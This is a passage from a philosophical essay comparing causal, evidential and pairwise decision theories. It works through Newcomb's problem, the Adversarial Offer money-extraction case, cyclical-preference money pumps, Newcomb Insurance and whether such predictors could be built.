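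An evidential theorist might blame her loss on being unable to commit herself in advance, since she would commit to looking and then taking the box for free if she could. Wells replies that causal theorists can't commit themselves either, yet they do better. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed argues that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which this is true. He says the example can be turned into four different problems, and that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in all of them. He adds a case in which causal theorists have the same opportunities as evidential theorists but end up worse off.

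Both sides now have further examples. Weatherson uses a signalling game, in which a person sees how a coin lands and a demon doesn't, to show that evidential theorists can foreseeably do worse than followers of some versions of causal theory. In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed offers you a choice of two boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. You can take either box now, or accept $1,000 to wait five minutes before choosing. A follower of causal theory turns down the $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer. If these examples work, we can't defend either standard theory by arguing that its followers end up richer.

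### Adversarial Offer

A causal theorist who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 has lost no money, but Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which she pays a seller when she could have walked away. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe the seller's predictions are 75% accurate.

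If you buy a box, the probability that it contains the $3 is only 0.25, so you lose $0.25 on average. Evidential and functional theory therefore both recommend buying neither box. Causal theory recommends buying one. The seller can't have predicted that you would buy both boxes, so whatever your present credences are, you must think that at least one of them is at least 50% likely to contain $3. After subtracting the $1 price, that box has a causal score of at least 1.50 − 1 = 0.50, so causal theory recommends buying it, even though you will expect it to be empty as soon as you pay.

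Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a stage that makes the loss certain. On Monday, having already made her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal theorist knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she can, and that buyers lose $0.25 on average. So she pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Even an evidential theorist would pay on Monday if she expected to follow causal theory on Tuesday.

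The seller can set a prize that makes her a profit even if she correctly predicts which box you will buy only slightly more than half the time. At 55% accuracy, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 works. Most people's choices are somewhat predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

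### What the newer theories buy

The pairwise theories also recommend buying. (This result comes from applying their rules to Oesterheld and Conitzer's set-up and isn't in the article.) Suppose that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. The conditional values in dollars are then:

| | Given that you buy box 1 | Given that you buy box 2 | Given that you buy neither |
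|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Buy box 2 | 1.625 | −0.25 | 1.625 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining suggests that both boxes are full. The margin of buying box 1 over buying neither is therefore

−0.25 − 0 + 1.625 − 0 = 1.375.

Box 2 beats abstaining by the same amount, and the two boxes tie. No matter how the seller's errors divide, buying either box beats abstaining by at least 1. Barnett's graded ratifiability ranks abstaining last, while tournament theory and Gallow's theory forbid it. If the errors divide evenly, followers of these theories would keep buying until the price reached about $1.69, at which point they would lose $0.94 on average. They would also pay the $0.20 on Monday, because they too can foresee Tuesday's loss.

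For Wedgwood's theory, the answer depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Buy a box | Buy neither | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome in the state | −2.25 | −2 | Don't buy |
| Average | −0.71 | −1.08 | Buy |
| Worst outcome in the state | 0.63 | 0.25 | Buy |

The best outcome is a gain of $2 whatever the seller predicted, so subtracting it doesn't change the evidential ranking. But a traveller who uses the best outcome as the benchmark goes to Babylon when Death's relatives are waiting there.

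The pairwise rule runs into trouble even without the second box. Suppose the seller has just one box, also priced at $1, and put $3 in it only if she predicted that you wouldn't buy it. If you buy the box, you do worse than if you had abstained, by $0.25 on average. If you abstain, buying would have been better by $1.25 on average. Together, these comparisons favor buying by $1, so the pairwise rule recommends it whatever you expect to do. A causal theorist who is more than 5/6 sure of buying the box would decline it.

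If the seller never errs, buying the single box still wins by 1, since −1 + 2 = 1. The rule then requires you to pay a dollar for a box you will know is empty. I find this harder to accept than the ride to Damascus, because here you can walk away.

### How a defender might answer

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can answer that they made the most of a poor opportunity. Someone who buys an empty box from the seller can't say this, because the other box had $3 in it. She could have gained $2 by buying that box, and she would also have done better by buying neither.

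A defender can still say that most people who abstain pass up a gain of $2. Under the pairwise rule, that is a greater failing than the buyer's, for the same reason that the traveller should stay in Aleppo. This position is consistent, but it makes the rule vulnerable to Schwarz's objection about the altered psychopath button, where comparing regrets led to a recommendation to press. Anyone who accepts the rule because its advice is intuitive has some reason to reconsider it here.

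Another response is to make yourself unpredictable. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz recommends staying undecided between the boxes, as he did with the black and white boxes. If the seller can't foresee which one you will take, you gain $0.50 on average. If she can, no choice or state of indecision is stable, but Schwarz still thinks that not buying is intuitively better, and he sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right.

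Tournament theory has a better version of this response. If you can toss a coin to pick a box, and the seller can only guess how it will land, the toss beats both abstaining and buying either box outright, so the theory recommends it and you profit. A causal theorist never strictly prefers the toss. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that you will randomize. If her predictions are never wrong, the toss is certain to lose you $1. Tournament theory still requires it, because it beats abstaining by 1 and buying either box outright by 1.5. A causal theorist who expected to toss the coin would decline to buy.

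You could also choose a whole plan on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. That removes the temptation to pay the $0.20, but it doesn't help when the seller makes only one offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider imprecise probabilities, which replace your single set of credences with several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. You score each act using the set that gives it the lowest expected value. Buying either box scores below 0 and abstaining scores 0, so you abstain. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 on every set, so you still take both. This rule keeps dominance and avoids the loss without comparing acts in pairs.

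### Paying to go in a circle

Cyclical preferences may also expose you to a money pump. Suppose you have x, but you prefer y to x, z to y, and x to z, each by enough to pay a small fee to trade. If someone offers you those trades in turn, you pay three fees and end up with x again.

You can escape the simplest money pump by thinking ahead. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, works backwards from the last trade, which you would accept because you prefer x to z. If you made the second trade, you would therefore end up back with x, having paid three fees. You would rather keep y, having paid only one, so you accept the first trade and refuse the second.

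He then describes a more persistent trader, who makes three offers in all and repeats any offer you refuse. You will accept the last offer whatever it is, so refusing an earlier one doesn't end the trading and only leaves you with an item you like less. You accept all three and pay three fees, even though you foresaw everything.

Tournament theory permits every option in a three-way cycle, and Gallow's theory breaks the cycle by discarding the weakest preference. Neither feature stops the money pump, because each trade is a choice between two options, and both theories then choose the one favored by the pairwise margin. Rabinowicz likewise points out that his pump works even on someone who could choose rationally among all the options at once.

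The preferences in cases like Gallow's Improvement Cycle depend on whether the predictor foresaw the trades. In another of Gallow's examples, which Schwarz discusses, boxes A, B and C are arranged in a ring. The predictor foresees which box you will end up with and leaves it empty. She puts $100 in the next box and a debt of $100 in the one after that. You take a box and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one.

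If the predictor foresaw only your first choice, you can't be money-pumped. After taking A, you know that B probably contains $100, so you gain $40 by swapping. You would then refuse to pay for C, because C contains a debt. You learn nothing about the boxes from the later trades, so their values stay fixed and can't form a cycle.

Swapping always looks better if the predictor foresaw which box you would end up with. If you swap A for B, she left B empty and put a $100 debt in A, so paying $60 to swap leaves you $40 better off than keeping A. If you keep A, she left A empty and put $100 in B, so swapping would again have been better by $40. Causal theory therefore recommends swapping, by a pairwise margin of 80. But if the predictor is infallible, swapping loses you $60 for certain, while an evidential theorist keeps her box and loses nothing. A persistent trader who made three such offers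 would return you to your first box $180 poorer, provided that the predictor foresaw the final box, so the pump works best when the trades are predictable.

This may not show that you were irrational. According to Schwarz, Gallow compares your successive choices to those of separate people, who can each act rationally and still ruin one another. Schwarz replies that this can't happen when the people all want to maximize the same total, as you do throughout the example. He thinks the case is more like Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a debt in a causal theorist's first box but leaves an evidential theorist's first box empty.

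Rabinowicz doesn't think exploitability alone proves irrationality. A trader could money-pump a couple who share their property but disagree about what to trade, even if neither has cyclical preferences. Rabinowicz compares someone who lacks control over her future choices to that couple. This defence suits Gallow's case better than Adversarial Offer. In Gallow's case, swapping is better whichever prediction was made, so a two-boxer can accept the $60 loss for the same reason she accepts being poorer than one-boxers. In Adversarial Offer, dominance doesn't support buying from the seller, and a single purchase doesn't involve conflicting choices at different times.

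### Newcomb's problem with insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, from his 2014 book, is also a sequence of decisions. A simple example, with rules and figures that are not Ahmed's, shows how a second decision can undermine a judgment about dominance. You take one or two of Newcomb's boxes. The predictor guessed only how many you would take, and she is right 99% of the time. Before you open anything, you must bet on whether she was right this time. Betting that she was right wins $2,000 or loses $6,000. Betting that she was wrong wins $6,000 or loses $2,000.

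By the time you bet, causal and evidential theory both recommend betting that she was right, which is worth $1,920 on average. In thousands of dollars, the four possible plans pay:

| Plan | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | 1002 | −6 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | 998 | 6 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was right | 995 | 3 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was wrong | 1007 | −1 |

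The sensible bet is that the predictor was right. But someone who takes both boxes and makes that bet ends up with $3,000 less, whichever prediction was made, than if she had taken one box and bet that the predictor was wrong. Someone who takes one box and makes the sensible bet ends up with $5,000 less, again whichever prediction was made, than if she had taken both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong. If dominance applied to whole plans, both people would have to make a bet they expect to lose.

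The simple argument for taking both boxes also fails if you know about the bet. When you know that you will bet on the predictor being right, taking one box is better by $7,000 if the opaque box is full, and taking both is better by $9,000 if it is empty. Causal theory then recommends one box if you are more than about 56% sure that you will take only one. The pairwise margin is still 2 in favour of two boxes, as in the original problem.

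### Could anyone run these experiments?

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, argues that some of these cases are much more realistic than others. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) says that someone could run an ordinary Newcomb problem with present technology. The predictor would only need to be accurate enough for evidential theory to recommend taking one box. She could do that using statistical patterns in what people choose, without supernatural power or an advanced brain scanner. Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly right in such cases.

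Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which may never be possible. If the simulation were conscious, you might be the simulated person, so causal decision theory would recommend taking one box. If the predictor ran several unreliable simulations, you might do best by choosing at random.

Neal also argues that nobody could set up Newcomb Insurance without fantastic technology. If a predictor simulated your thoughts, causal theory might give unstable advice, but he thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. If he is right, nobody will lose money on Newcomb Insurance any time soon.

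Whether a scheme is physically possible matters for arguments about exploitation. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that you might ignore Newcomb's problem because you will probably never face it, whereas other people have a reason to set up a profitable scheme. They have no such reason if the scheme is impossible. But an unrealistic case can still be evidence against a theory that claims to say what is rational in every decision. We just have more reason to doubt our intuitions about it, especially if filling in how the prediction works would change the decision, as Neal thinks it does when the predictor simulates you.

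Only some of the verdicts depend on near-perfect prediction. If Death is right only 75% of the time about each city, the margin for staying in Aleppo, where you would rather die, is still 200. In the version of Newcomb's problem with $100,000 in cash, the three options form a cycle only when the predictor is right more than about 90% of the time, assuming she wrongly fills the opaque box equally often for people who take two boxes and people who take the cash. MacAskill's bomb problem depends on a predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, so Neal's argument gives a defender of functional theory some reason to distrust the intuition about it.

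Adversarial Offer needs much less accuracy, but it also needs the right kind of accuracy. One of Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem is that nothing you know about yourself should change how likely you think the prediction is to be correct, given your choice. A seller who relies on statistics about her other customers may not meet that condition if you know which theory you follow. Suppose she has one box and predicted that you would buy it because people who share your theory usually do. If you abstained, she might not have foreseen it, and the box would still be 75% likely to be empty. On those figures, abstaining beats buying by 0.5, and the pairwise rule tells you to keep your dollar. But if followers of the rule regularly abstained for this reason, the seller could learn to expect it and start filling their boxes, which would give them a reason to buy again.
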